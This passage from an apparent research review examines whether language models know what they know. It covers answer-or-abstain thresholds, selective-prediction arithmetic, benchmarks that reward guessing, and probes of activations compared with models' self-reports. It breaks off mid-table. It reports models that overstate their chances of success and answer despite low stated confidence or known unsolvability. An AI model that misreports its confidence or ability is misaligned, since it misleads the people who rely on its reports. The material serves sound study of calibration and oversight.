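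On one task about authentication tokens, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. With 95% confidence, its true success rate was below 9%, so its estimate was at least 79 percentage points too high, or more than four units in log-odds. GLM-5.2 passed the task's automatic tests 26 times out of 32, so the tests weren't at fault. *Blind Spots* presents this task as an illustration, so this result doesn't show how common such errors are.

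The contract experiment also suggests that models misjudge tasks beyond the limit of their ability. Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. They left out the other 676, which probably included most of the borderline tasks. For example, if ten models each had an independent 30% chance of solving a task, all ten would fail it only about 3% of the time.

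A model can't overestimate its chances on tasks it always solves, so nearly all the overconfidence in that experiment must have come from the tasks that every model failed. For example, a model with an average prediction of 80% must have given those tasks at least 60% on average. GPT-4.1's profit of about zero also means it accepted contracts it couldn't fulfil about as often as those it could. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models, because a task impossible for the others may be borderline for them.

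An experimenter would have to sort the tasks by success rate, as with questions, to find out where most of the errors are. If a margin for error explained the mistakes, predictions would be nearly right for tasks with success rates close to 0% or 100%. Closer to the boundary, predictions would be too high about as often as too low. If the models instead underestimated the difficulty of every task, predictions would be too high at every success rate below 100%.

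Tasks that a model never completes need the most attempts. A model that fails all 16 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to 17%, so the task might be close to the limit of its ability. As with other self-reports, the experimenter should also check whether a different model could predict the results just as well from the task descriptions.

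## When does a model wrongly answer or wrongly abstain?

A model wrongly answers a question when it answers despite having too low a chance of being right to justify the risk of a mistake. It wrongly abstains when it declines to answer even though its chance is high enough. Noise in a model's judgement of borderline questions causes some of these errors. In experiments so far, the worst errors came from models answering questions they had very little chance of getting right, sometimes after stating a confidence far too low to justify an answer.

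### Coverage and error

In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and declines others. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model can lower its selective error by declining questions it would have answered wrongly, which also lowers its coverage.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of 40 easy ones correctly, a 60% chance on each of 30 harder ones and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 30. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. If it can correctly sort the questions into these three groups, its average results are as follows.

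| Questions it answers | Coverage | Error among its answers | Score if a mistake costs 0 | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 easy ones | 40% | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| The easy and harder ones | 70% | 20% | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| All 100 | 100% | 41% | 59 | 18 | −64 |

A risk–coverage curve plots error against coverage, and this model's curve rises from 5% to 41%. If the model couldn't tell which questions it was more likely to get right, its curve would be flat at 41%. Answering less often would then reduce the number of mistakes but wouldn't make its remaining answers more reliable. The curve's shape depends on how well the model ranks questions. How readily it answers determines its position on the curve, and the best position depends on how harmful mistakes are.

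### When an answer is worth the risk

Let p be the model's chance of being right and λ the cost of a wrong answer. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, show, the best rule follows from the average score for answering:

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)(p − t), where t = λ/(1 + λ).

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when p is above the threshold t. Answering when p is below t, or abstaining when p is above it, lowers the expected score by (1 + λ)|p − t|.

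If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 3, the threshold is 75%. Answering when p is 70% then loses 0.2 points on average, and answering when p is 10% loses 2.6. Wrongly abstaining loses at most the 1 point that a right answer would have earned.

Mistakes near the threshold can therefore be the most common and still do the least harm. Suppose a model's estimate of p has normal noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points, and the model answers whenever its estimate is above 75%. At a distance d from the threshold, noise costs it an average of

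(1 + λ) d Φ(−d/σ).

At the threshold, the model chooses wrongly half the time but loses nothing by doing so. The loss is largest about 7.5 points from the threshold, where it is only 0.07 points per question.

Uncertainty about p is also no reason to abstain, because the average score depends only on the average of the values p might have. A model that puts its chance of success between 65% and 95%, and at 80% on average, should answer as readily as a model that is certain its chance is 80%. Under Williamson's principle, the first model may not know that its chance is above the threshold, but answering still gives it a better average score than abstaining.

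The threshold for answering can also differ from the success rate required for knowing. The threshold is 50% if a mistake loses 1 point, 90% if it loses 9 and 99% if it loses 99, but there is no reason for the boundary for "I know this" to change with the penalty. Suppose that boundary is 70%. A model with an 80% success rate on a question then knows the answer, but should abstain if a mistake loses 9 points. If it abstains by saying "I don't know", its decision is good but its self-report is false. A model with a 60% success rate doesn't know the answer, but should give it if a mistake loses only 1 point.

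### Three causes of a wrong choice

Suppose a mistake costs 3 points and three models all answer a question that each would get right 40% of the time. Each loses 1.4 points on average, but for a different reason:

- Model A thinks its chance is 85%, so it has misjudged the probability.
- Model B correctly thinks its chance is 40%, but it answers whenever its estimate is above 30%, so its threshold is misplaced.
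- Model C also correctly thinks its chance is 40%, but it answers every question, whatever its estimate.

An experimenter who saw only the answers could not tell these models apart. Correcting A's estimate would make it abstain. Lowering the estimate to 20% would make B abstain but would have no effect on C.

A margin for error can be involved only when noise makes a model's probability estimate wrong. B's and C's estimates of their own chances are perfectly accurate, and an overestimate of 45 percentage points is too large for a small amount of noise to explain.

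### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". With no penalty for a mistake, the confidence threshold for answering is also 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models keep inventing facts after training that should discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

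OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Suppose a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero. The older model is slightly more accurate, but it would score lower than the newer one if each wrong answer lost even 0.05 points. The newer model also abstains poorly, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong. If each wrong answer lost more than about 0.85 points, it would score higher by abstaining on every question.

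Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper's example gives 2. A model that followed the instruction would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, and an experimenter could check this without asking the model how confident it is.

Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much right-or-wrong tests have changed any particular model. If it is correct, models learn a threshold close to zero, so they will guess as readily when they have a 10% chance of being right as when they have a 70% chance. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right,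 so a guess like this is far from borderline.

Models also answer questions that have no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in maths and science, which that training covers.

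These failures are far from the threshold, because a model can't be right about a question that has no answer. However, they are only indirectly about self-knowledge, since spotting a false premise is a judgement about the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, the fault lies in the decision rather than the model's estimate.

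### Do models respond to the stakes?

Wang and colleagues told models in the prompt what the penalty for a mistake would be, varying it from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They are averaged over penalties of 10 points or more, for which the threshold is at least 91%. A choice contradicts the rule if the model answered with a stated confidence below the threshold or abstained with one above it. The fourth column, calculated from the published averages, shows the typical distance between the stated confidence and the threshold for these contradictory choices. Scores are scaled by the size of the penalty.

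| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that contradict the rule | Average distance from the threshold | Score from its own choices | Score if the rule is applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 81% | 46 points | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 38% | 31 points | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 85% | 7 points | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 51% | 5 points | −0.79 | −0.37 |

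GPT-5-nano's main problem was how it decided whether to answer, rather than its confidence estimates. It typically stated a confidence far below the threshold and answered anyway, so it either did not use its estimate or applied a very low threshold of its own.

Qwen3-Next-Think's mistakes seem borderline only if we trust its stated confidence. Its calibration error implies that about 12% of its answers were right. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points, and the model answers with a stated confidence of 86% when its real chance of being right is 12%. Wang and colleagues calculate the expected loss from the stated confidence, which gives about 0.5 points. The expected loss is 8.7 points if we use the real chance instead.

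Applying the rule to stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models in this test. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. On a test this hard, with penalties this heavy, almost anything that made models abstain more often would raise their scores. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that stated confidence identifies the right questions to decline.

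A high abstention rate can also be misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

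Many of these abstentions were mistakes. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered only 7% of the questions under this prompt. Moon took the answers they had given when told never to abstain, and kept those for which the model's own probability of being right, after correction, was above 50%. This raised the share of questions answered to 46%, and 71% of those answers were right. With 1 point deducted for each mistake, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question.

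To rule out misjudged probabilities as an explanation, Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models partly relied on their own judgment of the answer instead of the stated figure, so the test doesn't fully isolate the decision to answer or abstain. But the OLMo 3 models, which relied mostly on the stated figure, hardly responded to the threshold either. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to it when Moon supplied the probability, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

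Applying the threshold outside the model ensures that it is followed, but doesn't make the model's probability estimates more accurate. Moon used one set of trivia questions to correct the models' probabilities, then applied the same correction to another set. With a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than never answering.

The largest commercial models may respond better to a stated threshold. Moon reports that in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, four such models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

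### Choices that follow confidence

Some models abstain more often when they are less confident. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had GPT-4o and three other models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and recorded each model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and was more likely to abstain when its earlier confidence was lower. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

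GPT-4o's abstentions were still not very well chosen. Its right answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%, and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%. Giving up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points for each point a right answer earns. The prompt specified no penalty, but it included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. The model may have been following those instructions.

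GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its token probabilities. If the probabilities for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions, answering the same number of questions, but choosing those with the highest probabilities, would raise accuracy to about 94%. GPT-4o's decisions about whether to answer used its confidence, but apparently left much of the information in it unused.

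In another experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike Moon's small models, but it was too cautious. For a confidence of C%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was roughly

1.80 × C − 97.6.

At 80% confidence this threshold is about 46%, although a model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%. At 100% confidence it is about 82%. The model's caution therefore varies, with the gap between confidence and threshold shrinking as confidence rises. But some of the caution was reasonable, because abstaining in this experiment meant asking an "oracle" model for advice, and the prompt didn't mention any downside to doing so.

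To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues added a vector for high or low confidence to Gemma 3 27B's activations. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence vector and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one. They made the vector by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where that preference was weak, so it might represent a general readiness to answer instead of confidence in a particular answer. As coverage, the share of questions answered, rose from 34% to 93%, accuracy on those questions fell only from 59% to 54%. This almost flat risk–coverage curve means that Gemma was barely able to choose the questions it would get right.

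*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 17 models with a game instead of asking them about their confidence. Each model was paired with a simulated teammate and first saw how often the teammate was right on 50 questions. For each new question, the model then chose whether to answer or delegate, aiming to maximize the team's right answers. If the model would be right with probability p and the teammate with probability q, the model should answer only when p is above q, and a wrong choice reduces the team's expected number of right answers by |p − q|. The threshold is therefore the teammate's ability, which is unrelated to the boundary between what the model knows and doesn't know.

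In Ackerman's earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash delegated many questions they could have answered, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered too many themselves. The pattern was much the same when models had no teammate and could only answer or pass, so they were probably not just misjudging the teammate. Either a misplaced threshold or a consistent error in the models' estimates of their own chances would explain these differences. Ackerman suggests that training has biased some models against delegating.

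The earlier report measured how well a model's choices matched its knowledge by correlating its choice to answer a question with whether it had answered correctly in a previous test. The highest correlation was 0.32. At that level, a model that was right on half of the questions and delegated half would make the right choice 66% of the time. Models could achieve some of this correlation by using clues such as the length of the question. When Ackerman controlled for several such clues, the relationship remained in many models but was weak.

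A misplaced threshold can lower this correlation, although the report treats it as a measure of self-knowledge that the threshold doesn't affect. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions correctly and can identify exactly which ones, but its threshold for answering is so high that it attempts only a fifth of those and delegates all the other questions. It never answers wrongly, yet its correlation is only 0.33. A low score for a model that delegates too much may therefore be due partly to its threshold.

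### When a model's doubts should not decide

When a model states low confidence but answers anyway, answering may still be the better decision. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four of their models, even after they controlled for token probabilities, but that it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A decision based on token probabilities could therefore be better than one based only on stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) raises a related concern in its title. If a model's confidence depends mainly on whether it is committed to an answer, agreement between its confidence and its decision is not evidence that either is right.

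Epistemic akrasia is believing something while also believing that you aren't justified in believing it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites Wang and colleagues' results as evidence that a model's stated confidence can fail to guide its decisions. But Agolli argues that such a conflict doesn't show which side is wrong, and that an agent can do worse by always deferring to its doubts.

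In Agolli's invented example, an agent reviews 1,000 of its conclusions after a warning that its reasoning was faulty. The reasoning was sound in only 100 cases. One process decides whether to keep each conclusion, and another uses different information to judge whether the conclusion is justified. The second process is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but of the 101 conclusions that it rejects and the first process keeps, 57 are sound.

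If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one, letting the doubts overrule it lowers its score from 50 to 37. The second process is right most of the time because most of the conclusions are obviously bad, and both processes reject those. Its overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often it is right when the two disagree.

No study has yet found a model that works exactly like this. Agolli's examples of hidden information in models concern whether an answer is correct, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Still, this hypothetical example illustrates why a choice that contradicts a model's stated confidence should not automatically count as an error.

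It also suggests that the doubts are better used to decide what to check. Suppose the agent reports the 101 disputed conclusions to someone else, gaining a point for each sound one and losing a point for each unsound one. Reporting them all unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13 points. If checking deducts 0.2 points per conclusion and catches every unsound one, checking them all first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Withholding them all, under a simple rule of abstaining when in doubt, scores 0.

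## Do probes of a model's activations have smaller margins than its words?

Probes could in principle have smaller margins than a model's words, but no published experiment appears to have measured both in the same model. Probes have detected changes to a model's activations that the model's own answers did not reflect at all. They have also predicted whether answers will be right somewhat better than the model's stated confidence does, though often only on the kinds of question used to train the probes.

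### Why activations hold at least as much as a report

A model computes its answer to a question about its own state from its activations. Someone with the model's weights and a full record of those activations could repeat the computation and get the same probabilities of "yes" and "no". They could therefore judge the state at least as accurately as the model reports it, and they might find information missing from the report.

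Information theory expresses this as an inequality. The mutual information I(S; R) is the average number of bits by which learning R reduces uncertainty about S. If a state S affects a report R only through the activations A, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; A).

For example, suppose that "yes" leads "no" by 1 logit after every injection and trails by 1 logit after every sham run. At temperature 1, the model says "yes" after 73% of injections and 27% of shams, but someone reading the logits would be right every time. A reader could always copy the report, which would reproduce its errors at every distance from the boundary, so the best possible reader can't have a wider margin than the report.

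An actual probe may do worse than this ideal reader. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, usually from one layer at one token, and it learns from a limited number of labelled examples. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 they got from the probability Gemma gave its chosen option. Gemma computes that probability from its activations at the same token, so an ideal reader would have scored at least 0.62. But the calculation involves finding which of four options is most probable, and a single weighted sum can't do that.

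The inequality also applies only to the activations that the report depends on. If a model reports on its answer after giving it, the report can depend on which answer the model sampled, and the activations before the answer don't determine that.

### Reports at chance and probes well above it

Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The experiment produced over 78,000 measurements, including sham runs and other controls.

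Most of the evidence about yes-or-no answers comes from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which Ferrara tested at several intervention strengths. Over 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, and guessing would give 0.5. For a yes-or-no answer with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

AUROC = ½ + (H − F) / 2,

so the models said "yes" only 0.14 percentage points more often after an intervention than after a sham. Even that small difference isn't good evidence of detection. Some replies were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, and counting those as "no" reversed the difference. Qwen almost always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral usually said that something had.

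Ferrara checked whether the activations contained any trace of the intervention by training a linear probe for each of these two models on 144 sets of activations from the altered layer and testing it on 48 others. The probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. With activations from four layers later, the probes made no errors for either model, although with only 48 test cases the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

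Mistral's rise from 75% to 100% illustrates how far a probe can fall short of an ideal reader. The model computes the later layer from the earlier one, so the later layer can't contain more information about the intervention. The probe on the earlier layer must have missed information in that layer, perhaps because Ferrara averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt.

The comparison between probes and reports was uneven, because the probes learned from labelled examples of the intervention and the models had none. After Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report such interventions, it reported them almost perfectly.

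GLM-4-9B claimed a change in 4.5% of sham runs and 6.7% of runs with the intended intervention, but in 38% of runs where Ferrara used a random vector instead. Its answers therefore carried some information about the random vectors, though a general push towards "yes" could explain the higher rate.

Qwen's stated confidence was more informative than its answers. In a smaller set of tests, it answered "no" in all 190 runs with a readable reply, but its average confidence in that "no" was 86% after a sham and 62% after an intervention. Confidence separated the sham runs from the intervention runs with an AUROC of 0.647. If the confidence figures followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best cutoff would classify about 61% of runs correctly, which is much better than the answers but far below the probe. This AUROC was the largest of eight such results, but its 95% interval runs from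 0.577 to 0.719, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. A more serious concern is that the intervention may have made Qwen less confident about everything. Asking for its confidence in answers to unrelated questions would help settle this.

Ferrara published only combined results for all intervention strengths. Ferrara varied the strength partly to estimate how often models detect interventions too weak to affect their output, but overall detection was too close to zero to support an estimate. The combined result does limit how well the models can have detected strong interventions. Ferrara's statistical test puts the overall AUROC below 0.5015. Even if all the detection came from the strongest tenth of the interventions, the models would have said "yes" at most 3 percentage points more often after those than after their shams, unless weaker interventions had the opposite effect. The probe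 results aren't separated by strength either, so we don't know how weak an intervention the probes could have detected.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a signal inside a model that hardly affected the model's answers. They injected one of nine concepts while the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, and measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling a reply. The text was identical with and without an injection.

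When the model was simply asked about the injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. With this method, the injection's effect on "yes" appeared only at about layer 48, although the injection covered layers 21 to 42. The effect was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, and it fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

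The last layers can lower the probability of "yes" without losing information. Suppose that at layer 60, "yes" leads "no" by 5 logits after an injection and trails it by 1 without one. If the last layers subtract 6 in both cases, the probability of "yes" drops from 99% to 27% after an injection and from 27% to 0.1% without one. The two cases are still 6 logits apart, so the last layers have only made the report criterion stricter. However, the model's answers about which concept was present also became less informative in the last layers, and a shift towards "no" can't explain that.

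Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the prompt explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the document did more than make "yes" more likely regardless of injection. Latin filler text of the same length had much less effect with this question. The document was in the part of the conversation that received the injection, so it may have changed what the activations contained as well as how much that content affected the answer.

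The same document made Llama 3.3 70B worse. Its accuracy, averaged over runs with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because its false-alarm rate rose to 97%. These figures imply that it said "yes" after about 73% of injections, so injecting a concept made "yes" less likely. Someone who knew this could still learn something from the answers by treating "no" as a sign of an injection.

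The researchers also asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a numbered list. With the document in the prompt, the logit lens at layer 62 gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept. But it gave "programming" an average probability of 43% across all nine injected concepts, so if each is equally common, an answer of "programming" is right only about 26% of the time. It gave "love" a probability of 39% when that was the injected concept, but an answer of "love" is right about 89% of the time.

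Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used only one injection strength for each model, so their results can't show how weak an injection must be for the signal at layer 60 to disappear, or whether the final answer would already fail at a higher strength.

The last layers can also make ordinary confidence less well calibrated. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of models on multiple-choice questions in many languages. LLaMA3's calibration error was 4.6 points in English but averaged 23.1 points in other languages. The layer with the best-calibrated confidence depended on the language. In English it was the final layer, but in many other languages it was somewhere in the last quarter of the layers, and calibration then got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mainly in English has adapted the final layer to English.

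### Contained, used and available

In his paper on epistemic akrasia, Agolli distinguishes three relations that a system can have to information:

- It contains information that someone examining its internal states could in principle recover.
- It uses information that shapes which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when challenged.
- Information is available to its self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

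A successful probe shows only that a model contains the information. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect whether a model was working from corrupted input. The models' stated confidence, however, worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible, and didn't reflect the corrupted steps behind it. The paper stresses that a probe that can read a state won't necessarily predict the model's behaviour.

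To find out whether a model uses information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did by adding confidence vectors to Gemma. Whether information is available to the model is harder to establish because it can depend on how the model is asked. In Ferrara's experiment, information about the intervention affected Qwen's confidence but not its answer of "no". In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, such information affected the answer with one prompt but barely affected it with another.

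*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives an example involving ordinary answers. Activations recorded just after an answer predicted which mistakes the model could correct, but its stated confidence and its verdict on the answer did not. The activations must have contained information, missing from both reports, about whether the model could produce a better answer.

The distinction matters for luminosity, which requires that a subject be in a position to know its own state. A brain scan might reveal that someone is in pain without putting that person in a position to know it. Likewise, a probe with a very narrow margin could let its user know a model's state even if the model had no access to it. The prompting results are less clear. One could argue that Qwen was already in a position to know about the injection and needed only the right question, or that the document gave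 it an ability it had lacked.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

An injection changes the activations, but whether an answer is true depends on the world. A correctness probe therefore has to rely on features that accompanied right answers in the probe's training data, such as signs that the subject is familiar. Those features may not accompany right answers elsewhere.

Probes of a model's activations can outperform the model's own assessment of its answers on familiar kinds of question. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which a probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The probes transferred poorly to other datasets.

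Some probes transfer better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly more accurately than its stated confidence or methods that didn't use activations, including on several other sets of factual questions. They did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

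A probing method that works on new datasets in one model can fail on them in another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset that supplied its training questions and by 15.2 points on other datasets. Gemma's probes had the largest advantage of any model's on one of the original datasets, but on new datasets they were less accurate on average than this baseline, as were Qwen's.

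When a probe fails to transfer to a new dataset, the activations may still contain the information. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. New probes trained on each of those datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96. Training on several datasets at once improved transfer by 23 to 42 points in three of the models. The original probes evidently used the wrong direction in activation space for the new questions.

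A probe that separates true from false statements in one set can rank them backwards in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes from the early layers were almost perfect on some statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked well on the negated statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a milder reversal. A probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other types of true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the types did well on all of them.

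A probe that reverses true and false will make its most confident errors on the cases furthest from its boundary, so these errors don't look like a margin for error.

A probe's good score, like a self-report's, may reflect the wording of a question more than the model's state. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on comparisons between numbers, one well-known set of truth probes was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, compared with 49% from the words alone.

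*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison less favourable to probes. Before a model had stated any answer, a probe of its activations predicted whether its eventual answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But a language model trained to read the visible text did about as well as the probe across different questions. The activations still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't be a clue.

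### Comparing margins at equal distances

A probe has its own threshold, which depends on its training data. If an experimenter trains a probe on equal numbers of uninjected runs and injections at strength 4, its threshold will fall at about strength 2. If the probe is right 95.8% of the time, like Ferrara's probe for Qwen, and its readings are proportional to strength with normally distributed noise, it will detect half of the injections at strength 2 and only 19% at strength 1. Since any strength above zero counts as an injection, the probe has a displaced criterion, much like a model biased against answering "yes".

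A probe's training labels determine what its boundary separates. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained one set of probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answers were right, and another to predict its stated confidence. Even an accurate probe for stated confidence would reproduce the model's overconfidence. A correctness probe is usually trained on whether single answers were right, so a 50% cutoff on its output corresponds to a 50% chance of success, even if the boundary for "I know this" is 70%.

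Randomness in a model's answers limits a correctness probe's AUROC, just as it limits d′. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each of half the questions correctly and a 30% chance on the rest, a probe that read these chances perfectly would score only 0.70. A probe that scores 0.75 on one dataset may therefore be less precise than one that scores 0.65 on another.

Even on the same test, the method that is more accurate overall may be less accurate near the boundary. Suppose a probe's readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 units. The model's own readings have a standard deviation of only 0.5 units, but one in five of its replies is a coin toss. Both methods have their thresholds at the boundary, and 90% of the test cases are 4 units away from it.

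| Distance from the boundary | Share of test cases | Probe's error rate | Report's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 4 units | 90% | 0.4% | 10% |
| All cases | 100% | 2.9% | 10.2% |

The probe makes far fewer errors than the report overall because most cases are easy, but it makes twice as many near the boundary. Which method has the narrower margin depends on how much error is acceptable. At a tolerance of 15%, the report's margin is about 0.8 units and the probe's is 1.6. At a tolerance of 1%, the probe's margin is 3.5 units, and the report isn't reliable enough at any distance.

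A fair comparison would test the probe and the report on the same concepts at the same range of strengths. The experimenter would set both thresholds to produce the same rate of false alarms, then compare the misses at each strength. The report's threshold would apply to the logits of "yes" and "no" instead of the printed answer. Otherwise, a model that always outputs "no" would appear to have no information about its state, even though a lower threshold might reveal some. The test should also include concepts absent from the probe's training data, because a probe that detects "bread" at strength 1 may miss "irony" at every strength.

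## Does training narrow the margin or move the boundary?

Training has made some models' reports about themselves much more accurate and, in the clearest cases, more sensitive. But part of the improvement may come from models saying "yes" more readily. The best trained detectors of implanted concepts miss almost every vector that points well away from those in their training data. Models trained to state their confidence honestly also do worse on unfamiliar questions.

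### Different ways to improve a report

Suppose a model's reading of an injection equals the injection's strength plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the model says "yes" when the reading is above 4. Training could lower this criterion from 4 to 2, halve the noise, or do both. It could also make the model respond only to an injection's component along a particular direction. The last column shows the effect of all three changes for a vector with a quarter of its length in that direction.

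| Strength | "Yes" before training | Lower criterion | Less noise | Both | Both, but for a misaligned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 16% | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 2.3% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% | 50% | 98% | 16% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Lowering the criterion lets the model detect more injections but raises its false alarm rate from 2.3% to 16%. Halving the noise makes the model miss more injections at strength 2, because the criterion is still at 4. An experimenter who tested only strength 4 would see a big improvement from the lower criterion and none from the reduced noise, although only the reduced noise makes the readings more precise.

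The boundary for "someone has added a vector" stays at a strength of zero under all of these changes. In the last column, though, the reports follow a narrower condition, whose boundary depends on the vector's direction as well as its strength.

### Training models to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts, injecting each at six strengths from 0.5 to 16. The training data also included runs with no injection and runs with random vectors, where the models had to learn to deny that a concept had been injected. They then tested the models on 121 concepts absent from training. These are the results for five of the models.

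| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct naming after |
|---|---|---|---|
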